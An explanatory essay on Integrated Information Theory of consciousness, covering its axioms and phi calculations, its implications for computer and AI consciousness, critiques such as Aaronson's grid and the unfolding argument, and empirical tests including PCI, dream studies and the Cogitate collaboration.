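IIT starts with experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start with the brain and look for the process that produces experience. Albantakis and colleagues begin with the fact that experience exists, list five properties that they believe every conceivable experience has, and turn each property into a requirement on physical causes. Their example of an experience is that of someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body.

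| Property | In the bedroom | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for the person having it | Its units must affect one another, not only things outside |
| Information | It is this particular experience | Its present state must pick out a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | The left side of the view is not a separate experience from the right | The whole must have causal power that its separate parts lack |
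| Exclusion | It includes the scene in view, but not the wall behind the person's head | One definite set of units must qualify, the one that is hardest to divide |
| Composition | The body is on the bed and the bed is in the room | Groups of units must have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

Space, time and a sense of self are not on the list because Albantakis and colleagues think an experience could lack any of them. They describe the step from the properties to the physical requirements as an inference to a good explanation, so it is not a proof. Exclusion seems the least secure of the five properties. Barrett and colleagues consider it reasonable but say it is not obvious from introspection.

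Integration is the easiest requirement to show with numbers. In a system of two units, A and B, each unit is either on or off and copies the other at every step. If both are on now, both will certainly be on at the next step. Cutting the connection from A to B means replacing A's influence on B with a coin toss. A will still be on, because it copies B, but B will be on only half the time. The probability that both are on at the next step therefore falls from 1 to 1/2. The loss is the probability before the cut multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one, which gives 1 × log2(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

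If B copies A but A receives nothing from B, cutting the connection from A to B still loses one bit of information, but cutting from B to A loses nothing. IIT measures a system's integration by the cut that loses the least information, so this pair is not integrated. For the same reason, a network whose signals only run forwards cannot be conscious under IIT, however complex it is.

To calculate the full measure, φ ("small phi"), researchers search over all cuts, including cuts into more than two parts. They measure causes as well as effects, by calculating how far the present state constrains the state before it, and take the smaller of the two results. They then compare φ across every overlapping set of units. The set with the highest value, called a complex, is the conscious one. Within the complex, they work out the causes and effects of each group of units and how these overlap. The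 sum of these components' φ values is Φ ("big phi"), the quantity of consciousness, and the structure the components form is its quality.

The search grows quickly with the number of units. Twenty units can split into two groups in 524,287 ways, not counting splits into three groups or searches of smaller sets of units. Barrett and colleagues raise a more basic problem. The formula needs the probability of the next state given only the present one, but at many levels of description a brain's next state also depends on its past, and then the formula has no unique answer. The theory also requires a search over every way of dividing a brain into units and time steps, which they say nobody has worked out how to do. They conclude that Φ is not well defined for real brains, and that the measures researchers use on brain recordings are proxies for it, not approximations.

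Some of the theory's results don't require calculating Φ. In 2019 Haun and Tononi used the theory to explain why space feels extended. In a grid where each unit connects to its neighbours, an unbroken patch of units can't be divided without loss, while a set of scattered units can. The patches overlap in the same pattern as the spots a person can pick out in their visual field. A later paper made a similar case for the feeling that time flows, using a chain of units with one-way connections. Barrett and colleagues think no other major theory offers an account of these features of experience. The matching pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show that such a grid would feel anything.

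### Why the theory stayed in Madison

IIT Wiki's *Integrated Information Theory* describes the theory as "largely developed" at the Center for Sleep and Consciousness. The centre is responsible for the wiki, so this is its own account, but the author list of a 2022 preprint supports it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) lists Madison's psychiatry department as an address for all 16 contributors. Several also had addresses in Virginia, Canada, Norway, Japan or Germany. Some seem to have worked in the department and continued to work on the theory after taking posts elsewhere.

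The core group has been stable. Albantakis helped write IIT 3.0 and was the first author of IIT 4.0 nine years later. William Mayner, a doctoral student, developed PyPhi, free software that does the theory's calculations. A user describes how each unit in a small system responds to the others, and PyPhi returns the causal structure and its Φ. Mayner calls it the main tool for theoretical work on IIT, inside and outside the laboratory. Outsiders can use it to check the Madison group's calculations, though this means they are usually relying on the group's own code. Mayner's dissertation extends the theory to perception, with a measure of how much of an experience's structure reflects regularities in the environment.

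Jeremiah Hendren, Matteo Grasso and Bjørn Erik Juel, who were also IIT 4.0 authors, wrote most of the wiki in close consultation with Tononi. It draws on *On Being*, a book Tononi has not yet published. The centre also announced three special journal issues on IIT in 2019 and 2020, one in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and two in *Entropy*. Albantakis and Tononi were guest editors of the first *Entropy* issue. The centre and ATR, a Japanese research organisation, planned a summer school on IIT and the structure of experience for October 2025, in Venice and Bertinoro. Tononi, Albantakis, Boly and Grasso were to teach students, postdoctoral researchers and junior faculty there.

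Other contributors have been based elsewhere. Christof Koch has explained the theory to general readers, and the Center for Sleep and Consciousness lists Marcello Massimini as a collaborator. Both wrote a 2016 review with Tononi and Boly in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* on how the theory applies to the brain. Masafumi Oizumi, first author on the IIT 3.0 paper, also worked at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Japan.

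### What the theory implies for computers

Under IIT, consciousness depends on how physical parts affect one another, not on the function the whole computes. Two systems can give the same output for every input and still have different causal structures. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that this is possible even when the systems pass through the same sequence of overall states. IIT therefore conflicts with computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

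Tononi and Koch applied the point to brain simulation in *Consciousness* (2014). They argued that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the machine. In their view, whether the computer is conscious depends on its hardware. They suspected that the hardware would break down into many tiny complexes, because each part of a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

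Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested that suspicion on a machine small enough to analyse. They designed a simple computer that stores its program in memory, as ordinary computers do, and had it simulate another small system exactly. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes one such computer and the system it simulates. The simulated system has four logic gates, which form a single complex with φ above zero. The computer has 117 gates, and its φ as a whole is zero. It contains only small fragments, whose causal structures are unrelated to those of the four gates.

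Findlay and colleagues showed that this conclusion holds whatever function the simulated system performs. They attribute the result to the computer's design. The simulated parts take turns using the same processor, so unlike the original gates, they never act on one another directly. They conjecture that machines with conventional processors or graphics chips would have negligible consciousness even if they simulated a human brain neuron by neuron. This is a large extrapolation from 117 gates, though the bottleneck they describe is common to such machines. The calculation also assumes that IIT is correct, so it cannot be evidence for the theory.

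Under IIT, consciousness does not require living tissue. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious as people are if its causal structure were close enough to theirs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel observes in *AI and Consciousness* that IIT may allow for machine consciousness more readily than its main rivals, since engineers could build hardware with as much integrated information as they liked. Findlay and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, could be conscious.

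In 2026 Tononi wrote an article in *Nature* with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block. They concluded that silicon-based AI is "unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is, and that researchers should treat it as not conscious by default. They argued that intelligence and consciousness are different things, that computational functionalism is open to challenge, and that, according to several theories, consciousness depends on what a system is made of or how it is built. They also worried that concern for AI would draw attention away from the welfare of people and animals.

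In his critique *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Steve Fleming concentrates on the first reason. Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions". Fleming objects that any ability a scientist could measure in an AI then counts as intelligence, however closely it resembles abilities that accompany consciousness in people. In his view, this rules out AI consciousness before anyone runs an experiment. He points out that research on human consciousness has advanced by comparing conscious with unconscious processing and finding functions that differ, such as people's ability to monitor their own thinking. He considers it an empirical question whether those functions need biology, and even if they do, engineers might one day reproduce the relevant biology in silicon.

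Fleming agrees that fluent language misleads people. Many suspect chatbots of being conscious, but few would suspect AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The objection to the broad definition of intelligence still seems fair, but it weakens IIT itself less, because the theory ties consciousness to physical structure and doesn't need that definition. Since Tononi's theory also allows for conscious silicon, it supports a narrower conclusion than the article's, limited to conventional computers.

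### The conscious grid

Under IIT, a capable computer may have no consciousness, while some very simple devices have a great deal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson based an objection on this in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* in 2014. He used an older definition of Φ, based on the split into two parts that lets the least information pass between them. He then described a system that multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a fixed matrix, chosen so that every group of outputs depends on every group of inputs as much as possible. As a result, there is no way to split the system so that little information passes between the two parts.

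With a small change to the definition so that it gives a single answer, Φ equals (n/2) × log2(p), or half of all the information in the system, where *p* is the number of values each number can take. If *n* were about 10^14, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates a polynomial, a calculation that CD players use to correct errors. Aaronson added that sparser networks, where each gate connects to only a few others, would have much the same effect.

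Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further, saying that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, which switch on when their two inputs differ, would be conscious. Aaronson estimates that the Φ of such a grid grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with a hundred times as many gates has ten times the Φ.

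Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He thought a theory should be tested against facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the cortex, yet removing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. Tononi also asked Aaronson to stare at a blank wall, arguing that the experience of empty space contains a vast number of relations, such as left, right, near and far, and that a grid's causal structure contains matching ones.

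Aaronson was not persuaded. He thinks that clear cases fix what "conscious" means, just as they fix what "hot" means. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, people would replace the thermometer. He also asked how Tononi knows that the cerebellum lacks a rich consciousness of its own, separate from the one that can speak. This objection is strong because patients can report that their own experience is unchanged, but ruling out a second, silent one takes the kind of common-sense judgement that Tononi refuses to accept about the grid. Our experience of seeing a wall also tells us little about whether the wall itself sees anything.

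In a newer reply, Barrett and colleagues suggest describing consciousness along several dimensions, with Φ as only one of them. A grid whose gates are all inactive would have a high Φ, but its consciousness would be minimal because its experience would never change and would contain only empty space. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it abandons Albantakis and colleagues' definition of Φ as the amount of consciousness. The reply also helps less with a grid whose gates keep switching.

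### The unfolding argument

Aaronson's objection depends on what people are willing to believe about grids. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) tried to show that no experiment could support IIT. They start from a mathematical result that IIT's supporters accept. Any network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that produces the same outputs from the same inputs, to any desired accuracy. Suppose a network feeds its activity back into itself ten times before producing an output. An engineer could lay out ten copies in a row, each passing its activity to the next, and get the same output. The second network is usually much bigger, but it has no feedback, so its φ is zero.

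Two robots, one with each kind of network, could behave identically and give identical reports about what they see. Under IIT, the first can be conscious and the second cannot. Doerig and colleagues argue that scientists study consciousness through reports and related behaviour, so every experiment would have the same result on both robots. This includes direct brain stimulation, which they count as another input. If the reports are good evidence of consciousness, the second robot refutes IIT. If supporters reply that the second robot is unconscious because its φ is zero, they are assuming the theory they need to test. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or outside science.

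One published defence, summarised in the blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), replies that the argument assumes functionalism and behaviourism. People have good reason to think that other humans are conscious, partly because they share the same kind of brain, and the defenders see no reason to ignore that when judging a machine. A further weakness is that the argument needs the premise that measurements of brain activity cannot count as evidence in such a test. If that premise were accepted, the argument would rule out almost every theory of consciousness, including those its supporters prefer.

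*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) answered that IIT undermines itself. If a robot with no experience can give the same reports as a conscious one, experience makes no difference to what anyone reports. But IIT's five properties come from what people report about their own experience, so accepting the theory would remove the reason for trusting its starting point. Supporters can reply that each person knows their own experience directly, without needing a report. That may protect the first step, that experience exists, but it helps less with disagreements over a property such as exclusion, where researchers have to compare what they each find.

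The unfolding argument seems weaker against experiments on people than against claims about machines. Human brains are broadly alike and full of feedback, so researchers can compare a person's brain when awake and in deep sleep, and check IIT's predictions against what the person says on waking. To apply IIT to a computer that behaves just like a person, Tononi and his colleagues would have to extend the theory from brains to a very different kind of system, and nothing the computer did or said could show whether they were right.

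## Tests of consciousness in people and animals

Nobody can measure Φ in a living brain, so researchers test ideas about consciousness by comparing people who are awake, asleep, anaesthetised or brain-injured. One method combines EEG with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A coil on the scalp delivers a magnetic pulse that lasts about a millisecond and is roughly as strong as the field in a hospital MRI scanner. The pulse sets off small electric currents in the cortex underneath, which make neurons there fire, and the EEG shows which other areas the activity reaches. *Eyes Open on Sleep and Wake* explains that the pulse acts on the cortex directly, whereas a sound or a flash of light would have to pass through the senses and relays deep in the brain.

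In 2005 Marcello Massimini, then working with Tononi in Madison, and colleagues used the method on volunteers as they fell asleep. They stimulated the right premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. In waking volunteers, the pulse produced fast waves under the coil, followed by slower ones that spread to distant parts of the cortex. In deep NREM sleep, the response stayed near the coil and soon died out, a sign that areas of the cortex had largely stopped affecting one another.

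Later recordings from inside the brain suggested a reason. In NREM sleep, neurons tend to react to a pulse by falling silent, as they do in the OFF periods that underlie slow waves, and this silence breaks the chain of cause and effect.

### The perturbational complexity index

Massimini moved to the University of Milan, where his group led the work to turn this contrast into a score. Casali, Massimini and others, including Tononi and Boly, published the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in 2013. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the calculation. Researchers record the EEG for 300 milliseconds after the pulse and estimate which parts of the cortex produced it. They then make a table with a row for each part and a column for each moment, using a statistical test to mark whether the part responded (1) or not (0).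 An algorithm related to the one behind zip files measures how much the table compresses. The less it compresses, the higher the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

In a simplified table with four rows, one for each part of the cortex, most entries are zero if only one part responds, so the table compresses well. It also compresses well if all four parts switch on and off together, because one row describes the rest. The score is high only if many parts respond and their patterns differ. These two properties, integration and differentiation, are the ones Tononi and Edelman had attributed to conscious experience in 1998.

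In 2016 the Milan group calibrated the index on 150 people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated all the conscious cases from all the unconscious ones. This test favoured the index, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same people. But 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, who show brief but definite signs of awareness, also scored above the cut-off.

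The index measures more than whether someone can respond. People under the anaesthetic ketamine lie still and do not answer, yet many later describe vivid dreams. In *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, Boly (2026) groups dreaming under ketamine and in REM sleep with conscious wakefulness, based on how the brain responds to the pulse.

The index could help most with patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Bedside examinations depend on a patient moving or following an instruction, whereas PCI requires neither. The Milan group tested 43 vegetative patients and found that nine scored above the cut-off. Some of the nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, and the index may have been wrong about others. No independent test could distinguish the two cases. *Beyond the brain* reports that scores above about 0.31 in unresponsive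 patients predict a good recovery. This doesn't prove that those patients were conscious when tested, since a brain may regain the capacity for complex responses before the person regains awareness.

The method has spread beyond Milan. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020), Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, including co-authors from Milan, applied it at a neurology centre in Moscow. Boly wrote in 2026 that the method was "moving toward clinical use". This is probably a safer description than that of the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which says, in describing a project that began in 2022, that clinics have already adopted it.

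The same project brought the index back to Madison, where Cirelli set out to test a version of it in freely moving mice and rats, using electrical or light pulses and probes that record hundreds of neurons. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation, this version reliably distinguished waking, NREM sleep, REM sleep and anaesthesia in preliminary results. But animals cannot say whether they were conscious, so the researchers have to assume that these states correspond to human ones. The probes also let them compare areas and layers of the cortex, which is hard to do through a human skull.

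Although IIT inspired PCI, the index does not compute Φ. It measures how large areas of cortex respond to external stimulation, whereas Φ concerns how a system's own parts affect one another. Other theories also predict that signals travel further in a conscious brain, so PCI's success is only weak support for IIT. A failure would have been more informative, because simple, local responses in a conscious brain would have been hard to reconcile with the theory.

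### Waking people to ask about dreams

Waking and deep sleep differ in much more than consciousness, which limits what comparing them can show. Comparisons within a single stage of sleep are cleaner, because people woken from the same stage sometimes report an experience and sometimes report nothing. For *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017), Francesca Siclari, Tononi and others repeatedly woke 32 volunteers who were sleeping under high-density EEG caps and asked what had been going through their minds just before. The volunteers could describe an experience, say they had had one but could not recall its content, or say there had been none. The researchers then repeated the procedure with seven people who had practised giving such reports.

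In both NREM and REM sleep, slow waves at the back of the cortex were weaker before sleepers woke and reported an experience than before they reported none. The researchers called this region the posterior "hot zone". In a final experiment, they monitored it in seven people during NREM sleep and predicted, before waking them, whether they would report a dream. They were right about 87% of the time, which is high for a signal recorded through the scalp, though the sample was small.

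*Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep* uses magnetic stimulation to compare sleepers who reported an experience with those who reported none. After a pulse to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, those who reported an experience had shown less regular low-frequency activity. Some differences were strongest over the back of the head. The study found no difference between the groups in how the front and back of the brain influenced each other.

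These findings depend on people remembering their dreams. Someone who dreamed and forgot it completely would report no experience, so the hot zone might reflect the ability to remember a dream rather than the dream itself. Allowing people to report a dream without its content helps, but it can't detect a dream that leaves no trace in memory. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, tried to separate experience from recall in sleepwalkers and people with similar disorders. Immediately after an episode, participants described an experience in 56% of cases, reported one they could not recall in 25%, and reported none in 19%. Activation at the back of the cortex again preceded reports of experience, and recall of the content was associated with further activation. These results make it less likely that the hot zone reflects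 only memory. But Siclari also co-wrote this study, and it too relied on what people said afterwards.

Other groups have had mixed results. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a commentary on the 2017 paper, lists several partial replications and one clear failure. In the failed replication, Wong and others used the same awakening procedure, analysed the recordings without knowing which reports they belonged to, and found no significant difference in the strength of EEG waves. The commentary concludes that the procedure is unreliable. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, a later review, finds no consensus on which brain activity goes with dreaming.

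Boly's Templeton project, which was due to end in December 2025, was to include 250 awakenings in 20 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes inside their brains. The electrodes should locate brain activity much more precisely, but they can't recover a dream that the patient has forgotten.

### Cogitate

Tononi and his colleagues expect IIT's main complex, the set of units that is conscious, to lie mostly in the hot zone at the back of the cortex. Neurons there form dense local grids, which should give a high Φ. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and others developed in Paris, puts more weight on the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. In that theory, information becomes conscious when a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, broadcasts it across the brain.

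In 2018, a group named Cogitate began planning a direct comparison of IIT and global neuronal workspace theory, according to The New York Times (2025). Tononi, Boly and Koch represented IIT, and Dehaene represented the workspace theory. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the agreed plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results. Researchers outside the two camps collected and analysed the data.

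The 256 participants viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for particular targets. The main analyses used pictures unrelated to the target, so that preparing a response would not be mistaken for seeing. Functional MRI measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 had epilepsy and had electrodes inside their skulls, and some of them were treated in Wisconsin.

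| Question | IIT predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | Mostly at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both regions carried the category, but the prefrontal cortex carried little or nothing about orientation |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted, and the second ignition was missing |
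| Which areas work in step? | Early and later visual areas, throughout | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

Software could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using prefrontal electrodes, where guessing would give 50%. It could also tell which way a face was turned using the electrodes at the back, but not the prefrontal ones. MEG gave a prefrontal accuracy of 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and even that signal may have come from elsewhere. These results favour IIT, but the two sides had agreed beforehand that this prediction was not critical for the theory, because IIT concerns the information a system has for itself, not what an observer can decode.

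The workspace theory did worse on timing. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both the start and the end of a picture. Poor equipment probably doesn't explain this, since many prefrontal electrodes responded when the same pictures appeared, and electrodes in visual areas detected the endings. IIT passed, but under lenient rules that required success on just one feature, such as category. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, and information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, while the face was still in view.

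IIT's clearest failure was its prediction about synchrony. The theory holds that seeing a face binds its details into one experience, so areas that respond to faces should stay synchronized with early visual areas for as long as the face is visible. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than predicted, and the brain's initial response to the picture explained most of it. In an exploratory analysis with a different measure, they found brief links between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, as the workspace theory predicts.

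IIT's supporters replied that the results overall back their claim that the prefrontal cortex is not necessary for consciousness. They said the synchrony was missing partly because only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, and that small eye movements might have shifted the image onto different neurons. The shortage of electrodes in early visual areas is a weakness of the experiment. The suggestion about lower frequencies is less convincing because they made it after seeing the data, but a new experiment could test it.

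More fundamentally, the study couldn't settle which theory is right because it tested where and when each theory expects brain activity, not Φ or the workspace itself. Supporters of either theory could therefore revise their claims about anatomy and keep the theory. Rival theories also share some of the predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is therefore about the limits of the measurements. Every picture was also easy to see, so the experiment never compared seeing something with failing to see it.

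### The same contest in monkeys and mice

Yuri Saalmann of UW–Madison leads a companion project in animals. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness* lists it as funded from December 2021 to 30 September 2026. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, published the project's plan in February 2026 in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which described the experiments as still to come.

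Macaques and mice will watch or listen to clear, long-lasting stimuli while fine probes record individual neurons. The researchers will also interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the monkeys and light in the mice, which Cogitate could not do in people. The workspace theory predicts that this will change how well the researchers can decode the stimulus from the parietal cortex, further back. IIT predicts that areas towards the back will still carry the information. Both predictions would be met if decoding got worse but stayed above chance.

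The workspace theory's predictions have also changed since Cogitate. In the human study, it predicted ignition when a picture disappeared, and silent storage between the picture's appearance and disappearance. Gibbons and colleagues now describe active, sustained maintenance, and say that the second ignition should occur only if the animal notices the ending. It is reasonable to revise a theory in response to evidence, but this revision makes the earlier failure count less against the theory. IIT still predicts lasting synchrony, which single-neuron recordings should test better than 12 electrodes did.

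### Is the theory science?

The Cogitate results set off a public row before *Nature* published them. The consortium announced them at a conference in New York in June 2023. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for the journal and doubted that it tested the theories in a meaningful way. In September he and others published an open letter, signed by 124 researchers, that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected that the experiment had not tested the theory's core ideas, and that IIT implied that even plants might be slightly conscious. They also said scientists had a duty to protect the public from misinformation.

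The philosopher David Chalmers, who was part of Cogitate, compared the word "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute", in a post quoted by ScienceAlert. Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, complained in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* that the letter singled out IIT for a lack of decisive tests that affects the whole field. Some evidence for this comes from a survey cited in *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025), in which only 15% of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory and 7% tested more than one.

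The critics set out their case at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in the same journal that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact", as The New York Times reported. Their reply, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, presents the dispute as a clash between IIT, which starts from experience, and a dominant computational approach that they think is in crisis.

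That may explain some of the hostility, but critics also fairly complain that nobody has tested the theory's central claim, that consciousness is identical to a causal structure measured by Φ. The unfolding argument suggests that such a test would be hard even in principle. "Pseudoscience" is still too strong a word, because IIT's supporters agreed in advance to a prediction about synchrony that could fail, co-authored the paper reporting that it had, and are testing it again in animals.

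### Have the grand theories earned their keep?

Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, neuroscientists at Western University in Ontario, extended the criticism to the whole field in *Neuron* in October 2026. Their paper, *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?*, concludes that they have not, according to Highfield (2026) in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*. They observe that Cogitate contradicted predictions of both theories but left both largely intact. In their view, the core claims of such theories are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively", so supporters can treat a bad result as a problem of implementation. They want researchers to gather solid data first and build new theories on it.

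Their main example is Owen's own work. About twenty years ago, his team scanned a woman in a vegetative state while telling her to picture herself in a game of tennis or moving from room to room in her house. The scans showed activity like that of healthy volunteers. Some later patients could use the same mental tasks to answer yes-or-no questions. The work began with the clinical question of whether a scanner could reveal awareness that bedside tests miss, and it did not draw on IIT or the workspace theory.

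PCI is a partial counterexample. It addresses the same clinical problem and can help patients who cannot understand or follow Owen's instructions. Tononi's theory led its designers to look for responses that were both widespread and varied. But the cut-off of 0.31 came from measurements on people, not from the theory, and a doctor can use the index without believing that Φ measures consciousness.
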